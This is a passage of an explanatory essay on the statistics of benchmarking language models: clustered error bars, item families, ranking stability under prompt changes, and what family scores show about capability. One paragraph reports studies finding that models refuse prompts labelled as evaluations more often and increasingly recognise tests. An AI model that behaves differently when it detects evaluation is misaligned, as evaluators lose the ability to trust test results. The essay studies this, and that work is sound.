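Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts in families of four. If the correlation within families, ρ, were 0.6, the design effect would be 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, and the 544 prompts would give as much information about mean accuracy as about 194 unrelated ones. The effective sample would range from 544 with no correlation to 136, the number of families, with perfect correlation.

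The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. It grows with the square root of the design effect. For a model with a mean accuracy of 80%, treating the 544 prompts as unrelated gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, but the correct figure at ρ = 0.6 is 2.9 points.

When the correlation is slightly negative, as it was for some answer-changing edits in the section on chance, the effective sample size is a little larger than the number of items.

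A tester doesn't need to know ρ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which come directly from the results:

standard error = (1/n) × √[Σ_c (Σᵢ (sᵢ,c − s̄))²]

Here n is the number of items, sᵢ,c is the mark for item i in family c, and s̄ is the average mark. The tester adds up the deviations from the average within each family, then squares each family's total. Unrelated deviations mostly cancel, but if a family's marks tend to be high or low together, the deviations add up and the error grows.

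Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three tests. Squaring the ratio between them gives the design effect, and so the effective sample:

| Test | What each group shares | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ simple error | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | A passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
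| MGSM | A maths problem | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less information about the average score. In MGSM, each of 250 problems appears in ten languages and so forms an item family. Its 2,500 questions provide about as much information as 710 independent ones.

A hierarchical model can make the same correction by giving each group its own random shift up or down. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that this agrees with Miller's formula if the correlation is the same in every group. If some passages have almost redundant questions and others don't, Miller's formula still works, but the hierarchical model's single correlation for all groups is an approximation. Both corrections are worth calculating because some families contain a light rewording and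 others a reversal.

### An error bar for 92.4%

The all-correct score needs no design effect, because each family already contributes a single mark. If every mark is a pass or a fail, Astra's standard error is

√(0.924 × 0.076 / 136) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

Humanity's First Exam gives partial credit, and marks between 0 and 1 vary less than passes and fails with the same average, so the standard error can be no larger than it would be under pass/fail marking. Given how much credit a single miss loses, it must be between about 1.9 and 2.3 points. Using the larger figure, the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, is 87.9% to 96.9%.

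That interval assumes the estimate follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Clustered standard errors have the same problem, and in simulations with grouped questions, a Bayesian model that included the groups did better. An all-correct score has one data point per family, so a test with 136 families is small by this standard. A Wilson interval, a common alternative for proportions, runs from 86.7% to 95.8%.

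The difference is larger near 100%. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that passes 50 families out of 50, as if its score were certain. But a model that would pass only 93% of such families in the long run has about a 3% chance of passing all 50.

The width of an error bar also depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from the randomness of the model's answers, so the error bar can be narrow. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test's questions even when the evidence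 is too weak to tell which would do better on new ones.

The 2.3-point error bar is for the second purpose. It treats the 136 families as a random sample from a larger population, though it isn't obvious what that population is. At best, it consists of other easy questions that earlier models had failed, so the error bar doesn't cover everyday requests. It also doesn't cover a different mix of abilities. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings on MMLU vary substantially between subjects, and an error bar based on more questions from the same subjects would miss that variation.

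Keller and colleagues also fitted hierarchical models to the results of 22 leading language models on three tests. The hierarchical models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. They can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, compares a task about small tables of data with a task about whether arguments are logically valid. A set of language models averaged about 83% on each. They answered individual table questions more consistently than individual logic questions, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to the next. Adding questions would therefore help a tester more on the table task, while repeating questions would help more on the logic task.

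### Comparing two models on the same families

Suppose another model scores 86.9% on the same 136 families, 5.5 points behind Astra. Its standard error is at most 2.9 points. If the two results came from separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2.3² + 2.9²) = 3.7 points

The lead would be about 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If the models were equally good, a gap of at least this size would appear about 13% of the time.

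But both models took the same test, and some of the luck in the choice of families affected both of them. If the writers happened to include many hard families, both scores would fall, and the difference would change less than either score. Miller's formula for a *paired* comparison takes this into account:

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual families. If r were 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 2.6 points and the same lead would be 2.1 standard errors, just past the threshold.

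It is easier to see why with whole families. Suppose model A passes 126 families and model B passes 118, so A leads by 5.9 points. Families that both pass or both fail don't separate the models, so the evidence comes from the families that only one of them passes:

| Only A passes | Only B passes | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2.0 points | 2.9 |
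| 13 | 5 | 3.1 points | 1.9 |
| 18 | 10 | 3.9 points | 1.5 |

In the first row, A passes every family that B passes and eight more. If the models were equally good, the chance of all eight favouring the same model would be less than 1%. In the last row, the models never fail the same family, and A's lead could easily be due to chance. The headline scores are the same in all three cases, so readers need the results for each family to test whether a lead is due to chance.

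The comparison should use one difference between the models per family. Treating the differences on individual prompts as independent would count one disagreement about Janet's ducks up to four times. For comparing mean accuracy, Miller gives a clustered version of the paired formula, which adds up the differences within each family before squaring them.

Comparing many models also produces false positives. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, and if the models were all equally good, about eight pairs would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, runs every pairwise comparison and adjusts the results for the number of comparisons. It also calculates clustered standard errors and estimates how many questions are needed to detect a given gap.

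Miller's formula for that last calculation also applies to families. An unpaired comparison would need about 480 families to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5.5-point difference between models with these scores. A paired comparison with a correlation of 0.5 would need about 250, still nearly twice as many as Humanity's First Exam has.

### More families, more variants or more attempts?

A tester with a limited budget can write more families, add variants to each one, or make more attempts at each variant. *Generalizability theory*, which educational researchers developed for tests with several raters and occasions, estimates how much each of these would help. The tester runs a small pilot, measures how much of the variation in marks comes from each source, and predicts the error of larger designs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*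 adapts the method to language models. Without the terms for judges and temperature, its formula for the variance of mean accuracy is

variance = F/N + W/V + I/(NV) + A/(NVR)

with N families, V variants of each and R attempts at each variant. F is the variance between families. W is the effect of a wording that helps or hurts across the whole test, I is the effect of wordings on particular families, and A is the variation between attempts. N appears under F, I and A but not under W, so adding families can't correct for a badly chosen prompt used throughout the test. If each family has its own specially written variants, no wording is shared and W drops out.

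Take a model with a mean accuracy of 80%, for which families account for 60% of the variance, variants within a family for 15% and attempts for 25%. These shares are invented, and they give a within-family correlation of 0.6:

| Families | Variants of each | Attempts at each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4 | 1 | 600 | 2.7 points |
| 150 | 4 | 4 | 2,400 | 2.6 points |
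| 150 | 16 | 1 | 2,400 | 2.6 points |
| 600 | 4 | 1 | 2,400 | 1.4 points |
| 2,400 | 1 | 1 | 2,400 | 0.8 points |

Quadrupling the attempts or the variants barely reduces the error, while quadrupling the families halves it. The last design estimates mean accuracy most precisely, but it has only one variant per family, so it can't be used to calculate a family score.

An actual budget test in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* supports similar advice. It used a pilot of 30 MMLU questions to plan how to spend the remaining model calls. The plan was to add the other 170 available questions first, and new prompt wordings only after those ran out. Asking each question three times with one prompt gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same budget. Asking each question once worked well until the questions ran out, after which the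 error stopped falling. At larger budgets, the planned design had about half that error.

Repeated attempts reduce uncertainty less when a model is more consistent. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated attempts at the same coding problem, depending on the model. Even unlimited attempts would reduce the standard error of mean accuracy by only about 3% at a correlation of 0.95, and by 23% at 0.59. The reduction is limited because more attempts can remove the randomness in the answers to each prompt, but not the differences between prompts (*Beyond the Singular*, 2025).

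*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variation in its results to repeated runs. This figure covers only differences in overall performance between complete runs. Random changes on individual questions would fall into the quarter of the variation that the analysis leaves unexplained.

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more predictable, but it is not a good substitute for more attempts. Miller gives the example of true/false questions on which a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so a 60% chance of success becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes 0%. This removes the randomness in its answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single attempt is 1/4 in both cases, but at zero temperature, more attempts can't reduce it.

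If an AI judge marks the answers, adding judges may help more than adding questions. In a pilot on AILuminate, a safety test, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and disagreements between judges on particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) adds that more questions can't correct for a judge that favours one system, because the same bias affects every question.

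Under all-correct scoring, adding variants or raising k in pass^k makes a family harder to pass, so a tester should choose both numbers to suit the claim and use the rest of the budget to add families. For a model with an all-correct score of 70%, going from 150 families to 600 reduces the standard error from 3.7 points to 1.9.

The tester can also decide when to stop as the results come in. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a hierarchical model of attempts within questions and questions within larger groups, so that testing can end earlier on some questions than on others. With pass-or-fail family scoring, a simpler method is to stop testing a family after one wrong answer, since the remaining variants can't change its mark. This saves money, but the tester then can't calculate mean accuracy in the usual way or find out whether the model would have failed only one variant or all of them.

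## Does scoring by family change which model comes out ahead?

Scoring by family sometimes changes which model comes out ahead, but mostly when the models were close to begin with. Studies often merge two questions. One is whether the order changes when the tester keeps the scoring rule but uses different variants, such as paraphrases instead of the original wording. The other is whether the order changes when the tester keeps the same results but switches the rule, for example from mean accuracy to the all-correct score. In the three-model example, switching the rule put model B ahead of model A, but most of the published evidence covers switching the variants.

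### Fifteen harmless changes

The October 2026 version of *Brittlebench*, a project led by researchers at Meta, uses 15 answer-preserving changes in four groups:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word level | Typos, dropped common words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words, split words |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or new lines at both ends |
| Additions | A persona, an emotional appeal, an explanatory paraphrase |
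| Paraphrase | Different words, different sentence structure, free rewording |

The researchers applied these changes to six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. They ran GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They also ran three Qwen3 models and three Llama models, whose weights anyone can download.

The headline drop of up to about 21% matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B. Its average accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, from 43.5% to 21.9%, when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end, so it lost about half its score. The larger models lost less. Claude Opus 4.5's largest drop was 6.5 points, from runs of extra spaces, and GPT-5's was 9.3 points, from typos, which each word had a 50% chance of getting. Free rewording had almost no effect on Claude but lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 4.6 points.

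To check that the changes were harmless, the researchers used GPT-5 to review 2,400 variants made with the four riskiest changes (typos and dropped, merged or split words). Only five (0.2%) had lost information needed for the answer. Three people reviewed a smaller sample, and GPT-5's verdicts matched theirs in 94% of cases. If GPT-5 also passed nearly all of that sample, the people must have rejected about 6% of it, so the true share of faulty variants may be higher than 0.2%. The audit also didn't check whether the changes made the questions harder to read.

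*Brittlebench* then calculates how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong marks comes from changes to the prompt:

prompt share = Σ_b P_b / Σ_b V_b

V_b is the total variance of the marks on test b, and P_b is the part due to differences between versions of the same question. The rest reflects some questions being harder than others. The prompt share, P_b/V_b, is about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude. These shares are upper limits because they include any run-to-run variation. A share of one half corresponds to a within-family correlation of about 0.5.

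The prompt share is above half on MMLU and GPQA and lower on the other four tests. The researchers suggest that the models have reached similar levels of knowledge on these two tests, so they differ mainly in robustness. Guessing could also explain the result, especially on GPQA, which is very hard.

### What "63% of cases" means

*Brittlebench* found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Each case compares the models' ranking on one original test with their ranking after one transformation of that test. GPT-5 and Claude were not included. The paper describes no filter for near-ties or statistical significance, so any swap seems to count, even between models a fraction of a point apart.

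The published averages over all six tests suggest that most of the swaps were small. Without worked examples in the prompt, only 6 of the 15 changes alter the average ranking, and each swaps one pair of adjacent models. In four of the six, the pair is Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which start 1.7 points apart. The leader changes only once, when padding with spaces puts Qwen3-8B ahead of Qwen3-32B. Someone choosing a model for one task could still see larger changes, because averaging over six tests hides swaps that go in opposite directions.

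### Studies with steadier rankings

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found much more stable rankings. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six tests and ran 34 models on them. Most models lost accuracy. On MMLU, 28 did worse on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better. Depending on the test, the average model gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of the questions.

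Yet the order hardly moved. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with *Kendall's tau*, which compares every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that swapped order is (1 − τ)/2. Tau was above 0.9 on all six tests, so fewer than 5% of pairs swapped.

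Their method favours stable rankings, though. They drew 1,000 samples, each with a randomly chosen version of every question, and took each model's median accuracy. The samples mix the original and all five paraphrases, so the quirks of any one paraphrase largely average out. *Brittlebench* instead compares the original with one transformation at a time.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, also tested one kind of change at a time. They either replaced words with synonyms or changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive, and ran 23 models on three tests:

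| Test | How answers are marked | Questions | Average drop, synonyms | Tau, synonyms | Average drop, structure | Tau, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choice of option | 15,858 | 7.7 points | 0.98 | 1.6 points | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | Overlap with text from a passage | 1,000 | 3.4 points | 0.93 | 2.7 points | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | AI judge with medical criteria | 135 | 1.3 out of 50 | 0.89 | 0.5 out of 50 | 0.87 |

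Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle, while Lunardi and colleagues say that a tau above 0.9 largely preserves the order. These conclusions are closer than they sound. Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs changed order.

The most dramatic results come from an older paper, *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), which tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 200 rewordings of the instructions for most tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by an average of 28 points and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46. In 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic rewordings, at least one pair of rewordings gave a negative tau, meaning that most pairs of models swapped order between them. People had checked the rewordings, and including the faulty ones barely changed rankings based on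 many rewordings at once. The models are all obsolete, and some could barely follow instructions.

### Close models swap easily

Whether two models swap depends on the gap between them and on how differently the change affects them. If the difference between their shifts follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s, and the leader is ahead by g, then

chance of a swap = Φ(−g/s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured an s of 2.6 points in a study that changed the people who judged the models' answers, rather than the wording of the questions. With that value, a lead of 0.8 points has a 38% chance of reversing, and a lead of five points has a 3% chance.

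Longer leaderboards have smaller gaps between models and more chances for two to swap places. Jha calculates that the same disturbance would move at least one model 28% of the time on a leaderboard of six models, 86% of the time with ten, and almost always with twenty. In Jha's own data, the two groups of judges picked opposite winners in 9.2% of the comparisons where each group was unanimous, yet all six models kept their places. Jha warns that a ranking can stay the same simply because no two models were close enough to swap.

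Some leads are too small to mean much even when the wording stays the same. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined a February 2026 leaderboard for SWE-bench, a test of repairing software. The 80% intervals for both leaders' ranks ran from first to sixth, and 13 models belonged to the leading tier. *STRABLE* (2026) derives a related result for two separate tests of the same size. Their rankings converge as the tests grow, and the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart determines how quickly.

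Many of the models that swapped places in the newer studies did so because their original scores were close. On AMEGA, 13 of the 23 models started within four points of one another on the 50-point scale. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from eighth to twelfth when synonyms replaced the original words. The four models that overtook it had been at most 0.4 points behind on the score for similarity of meaning. A count of ranking changes would be more useful if it included only reversals of leads that were statistically significant on the original test.

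### Uneven effects matter more than large ones

A change that costs every model eight points leaves the order intact. The results for the six open-weight models in *Brittlebench* show how little the average drop reveals. The table uses *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is based on how many places d each of n models moves:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

| Change | Average drop | Smallest to largest drop | Spearman correlation with original order |
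|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.3 points | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Typos | 8.2 points | 7.1 to 9.3 | 0.82 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 11.2 points | 4.6 to 21.6 | 0.67 |
| New lines at both ends | 2.4 points | −0.4 to 8.1 | 0.63 |

The drops are averages over six tests, while the correlations come from separate rankings on each task. New lines lowered accuracy less than a third as much as typos did, but they changed the rankings more because they affected some models badly and others not at all. Spaces around punctuation barely lowered accuracy, yet the correlation still fell to 0.91. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six models gives a correlation of 0.94, so even the spaces caused more than one such swap per task on average.

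The MMLU results from Kostić and colleagues fit this explanation. Synonyms caused by far the largest drop, but the 20 models that started above 50% all lost similar amounts, between 5.7 and 10.2 points. Some of that loss may come from poor variants. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the right answer changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A bad synonym like this can lower every model's score without changing which one is ahead.

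### The grader can reorder models

Hua and colleagues found that rigid grading can also change how models rank, because some models lose marks for the form of their answers. In *Brittlebench*, a program looks for the chosen letter inside a marked answer field. When the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its answers were probably missing or unreadable rather than wrong.

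The largest reversal in *Brittlebench* may also be partly a problem with the setup. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, Qwen3-32B led Llama 3.3 70B by 65% to 54% without padding but trailed by 20% to 49% with it. That reversal is far too large to explain as a near-tie. But Llama3-8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 74% on 100 questions from the same test in the GSM-Symbolic study. The low scores without padding suggest that the prompts or the grader were already causing problems.

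On HumanEval, a programming test, the models copied misspelled and split words from the prompt into their code, so the code would not run. Word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The grader was right to fail code that doesn't run, but these failures do not show that the models misunderstood the problem.

In the study by Kostić and colleagues, rankings were least stable on the tests with freer answers. Those tests also had far fewer questions, so the study cannot separate the effect of grading from the other causes of instability.

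### The same swap can look large or small

Suppose two neighbouring models swap places in a ranking of six. *Brittlebench* would count this as a changed ranking in its 63% figure, just as it would count a complete reversal. Spearman's correlation is 0.94, which looks stable, but tau is 0.87, below the 0.9 that Lunardi and colleagues found on every test. In a ranking of 34 models, up to 28 of the 561 pairs can swap before tau falls below 0.9.

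Weak models raise tau further, because they almost never overtake strong ones. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) shows this with 75 search systems ranked by people and by an AI judge. Removing the bottom 15 systems lowered tau from 0.89 to 0.84. Lunardi and colleagues' 34 models had average accuracies from 87% down to 24%, and six of them scored 24%, about what guessing would give. If 28 pairs of models had swapped order, all among the other 28 models, tau for just those models would be 0.85.

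Mizrahi and colleagues report the lowest tau for each task, which exaggerates the typical disagreement. Two hundred rewordings make 19,900 pairs, and the most extreme of these will look bad even if most rewordings agree. Each reworded instruction also had only 100 test questions, so a model's accuracy had a standard error of up to five points. They used a version of tau that adjusts for ties, called tau-b:

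τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U))

P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q the number in the opposite order, and T and U the numbers of ties in the two rankings.

For agreement among all the rewordings at once, they used *Kendall's W*. If m rewordings each rank n models, R_i is the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ is the average of those sums, then

W = 12 Σᵢ (R_i − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

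Kendall's W is 1 if every rewording ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. With this many rewordings, it almost equals the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two rewordings. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder ones. Even allowing for the small samples, a single wording of the instruction was probably a poor basis for ranking the models of that time.

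The studies disagree mostly because the models' scores are close and the studies use different statistics. Grading probably accounts for some of the largest swaps in rank, but the average drop in accuracy explains little.

### Steady totals can hide unstable answers

A ranking can stay steady even when a model's answers don't. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens (roughly 21,000 characters) of meaningless made-up words in front of questions from four tests. Each of eight models tried each question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any test, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. But some questions became much harder and others much easier, and these changes largely cancelled out.

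If Δᵢ is the change in a model's success rate on question i, then

instability = (1/N) × Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

Zhang and colleagues also report the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Chance alone would make both figures positive, so they estimated its effect by resampling the attempts without added text, then subtracted it. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro:

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
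|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The most accurate of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranks seventh for stability. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are one point apart in accuracy, but GPT-5.4 loses more than twice as much on its worst tenth. Low instability can also reflect low accuracy. GPT-4.1 looks stable on Humanity's Last Exam partly because it gets only 3.8% of the questions right, so its score can't fall much.

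The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. A tester therefore can't fix the problem by removing a few fragile questions.

Most of these models answered without reasoning first, and the rest used the lowest reasoning setting. Having GPT-4.1 work step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 and its loss on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. In *Brittlebench*, step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 much less, reducing its average drop under three word-level changes from 2.8 points to 2.4. Reasoning may help models ignore irrelevant text more than it helps them repair a damaged question.

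### Changing only the rule

The results from Zhang and colleagues can also be used to compare scoring rules. Treat each question with and without the made-up words as a family of two. The per-family minimum is then the lower of the two success rates, and its average over all questions is

accuracy without added text − (instability − change in accuracy)/2

The last term is the average loss on questions that got harder. The result is approximate because the instability figures already include a correction for chance.

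On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.5 by one point on the original questions. When the mean includes the questions with added text, GPT-5.5 leads by 0.2 points. Switching from the mean to the minimum rule widens that lead to 1.3 points but leaves all eight models in the same order. The rule mattered more on SimpleQA, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite leads GPT-5.4 by 2.3 points on the mean but is level with it under the minimum rule. With at most 500 questions per test, gaps this small could be due to chance.

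Larger reversals are possible when one model's errors cluster more than another's. Suppose one model gets 90% of variants right with a within-family correlation of 0.2, and another gets 88% right with a correlation of 0.8. Under a beta-binomial distribution, the first gets every variant right in 72.9% of families of four and the second in 84.0%, so a two-point lead becomes an 11-point deficit. A similar reversal occurred on MedQA, where MedLlama3 narrowly beat BioMedical Llama3 on the original questions but lost 18% to 31% when all 26 versions had to be right, although that comparison changes the variants as well as the scoring rule.

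Mizrahi and colleagues found that rankings also depended on whether they used a model's average accuracy across instructions or its accuracy under its best instruction. On a rhyming task, Falcon and Vicuna tied for first with 74% under their best instructions but averaged 17% and 15%. A developer who picks the instruction with the highest accuracy should confirm the choice on new questions.

Scores that require only one correct answer can fail to separate models. Suppose two models succeed on 70% and 90% of independent attempts. With five tries, their chances of at least one success are 99.8% and almost 100%, while their chances of succeeding every time are 17% and 59%. Humanity's First Exam also has this problem, with its top five models all tied at 100% on the best-case score.

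Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, measured the effect with 19 models that had to complete tasks by sending a series of requests to other software. Each model tried each task five times. These were repeated attempts at identical tasks, not variants, but the arithmetic is the same:

| Rule | Lowest model | Highest model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five succeeds | 85.4% | 92.3% | 7 points |
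| All five succeed | 42.2% | 86.1% | 44 points |

Wan and colleagues estimate the noise at about seven points. Under the at-least-one rule, the best and worst models are only that far apart, so even they can't be reliably distinguished. The all-five rule clearly separates many of the models.

On very hard tests, the at-least-one rule is more informative than the all-five rule. If two models succeed on 10% and 30% of attempts, both will almost never succeed five times in a row, so both score close to zero under the all-five rule. Under the at-least-one rule, their chances of success in five attempts are 41% and 83%.

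## What does a family score license us to say about capability?

A family score describes how a model answered a particular set of questions. Most people who read one want a broader conclusion, for example that the model can solve grade-school arithmetic problems however someone words them. Getting from a high score to that conclusion takes three premises:

1. The variants in each family demand the same ability.
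2. The transformations in the test represent the ones that matter in use.
3. The model's success doesn't come from having learned the test's own templates.

If all three premises are true, the score is good evidence that the model has the ability and keeps it when the question changes. But each premise is open to a serious objection.

### Do the variants demand the same ability?

Even the base question about Janet's ducks requires a model to read the story, choose the steps and do the sums. The parrot version also requires it to notice that the neighbour's eggs cancel the parrot's. A model with perfect arithmetic could therefore fail a family that the tester labelled "arithmetic".

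The skills a task is labelled as testing can change the conclusion about a model's capability, even when its answers stay the same. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, ran seven open-weight models on eight tasks with reworded prompts, then estimated the models' skills in two ways. In the first analysis, they attributed poor scores on recommending films only to poor social reasoning. In the second, they also allowed for a lack of world knowledge, and the estimates for social reasoning were much higher.

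One remedy is to test the component skills separately, as *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends. If a model can work out (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 but fails on the parrot version, arithmetic isn't the problem. The objection is also weaker against a high score than a low one, because a model that passes every version has coped with all their extra demands, unless a single shortcut works for the whole family.

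Psychologists have a further check for this. They call an ability a *construct*, meaning something that nobody can measure directly. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores on different tests of one construct should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that construct from others (discriminant validity). Agreement within a family is weak evidence of this kind, because the variants share a story as well as a skill. The evidence would be stronger if models that did well on the families also did well on arithmetic tests in other formats, and if family scores were less closely related to spelling scores.

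### Do the tested changes represent the ones that matter?

Nobody has a list of all the ways people might phrase a question, so nobody can draw a true random sample from it. Jo and Wilson express the problem with a simple formula:

observed mark = ability on the question + effect of the wording + random error

Averaging over wordings measures the ability only if the effects of wording cancel out across the phrasings people naturally use. Test writers usually supply one phrasing per question, and the same few people write them all, so the effects may all bias the score in the same direction. Generating more variants helps, but Jo and Wilson point out that no generator can match the true range of phrasings.

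This problem affects the all-correct score even more than the mean. A rare wording that confuses the model barely changes its average over natural phrasings, but the model fails the whole family whenever the tester includes that wording.

Models may also pick up on differences between test prompts and ordinary ones. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* compared prompts labelled as evaluations with prompts labelled as ordinary use. Six models refused the evaluation prompts more often, by 7.5 to 13 percentage points. The two sets may have differed in other ways, and the author's summary, *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, reports less clear results from inserting single test-like clauses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. I doubt this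 affects sums about eggs, but it could easily affect a test of honesty or refusal.

The best reply to these objections is to make a narrower claim. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) distinguishes a general ability from an ability in a particular setting. To test an ability in a particular setting, the tester should use only changes to the test items that the model could meet there. A shop that wants a model to answer customers can sample its own customers' messages, which is much easier than sampling the English language.

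Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model would do on the same problems with harder arithmetic.

### Did the model learn the task or the test?

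Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, because he has seen every vase before and memorised its label. Showing him a new vase would expose this, but giving him better lighting or a different table would not.

Scoring by family detects a model that has memorised single answers, but a model can also learn the pattern of the families. If every added sentence in a test is irrelevant, a model can pass by ignoring added sentences, and then fail when one of them matters. The BERT models trained on checklists learned such shortcuts. This can happen even when developers don't train on the test. Bean and colleagues observe that when many people work to raise scores on one benchmark, they end up selecting methods that suit it.

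A tester can respond by keeping families private, as Google DeepMind does with most of Humanity's First Exam, and by holding back whole templates and types of change. Holding back more questions from a public template is much less useful. Some doubt will remain because, as Harding and Sharadin acknowledge, it is unclear how much rewording turns a memorised question into a new one.

But memorisation doesn't always matter. If an auction house handles only vases that Kevin has already seen, he has the ability it needs, even though he lacks the general ability to detect forgeries.

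### What passing can and can't establish

Gardner and colleagues state that families like their hand-edited ones have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model draws the line between right and wrong answers in the wrong place, but a pass can't confirm that the line is correct, because nobody can write and label every possible variant of a question. The all-correct score is therefore an upper limit, since adding variants can lower it but not raise it. Gardner and colleagues add that ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

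They are right if "confirm" means ruling out every exception. But a pass can still be strong evidence, in two ways.

A family score can rule out particular rival explanations. If a model passes 20 pairs like the one about Marsilea and Brabejum, it can't be giving the same answer to both questions in each pair, and a model that was guessing would pass all 20 less than once in a trillion attempts. The score may not rule out a shortcut that the tester hasn't thought of.

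Random sampling provides the other kind of positive evidence. Suppose a tester defines a population of families, draws n of them at random, and the model passes them all. If the model would fail a share p of the population, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

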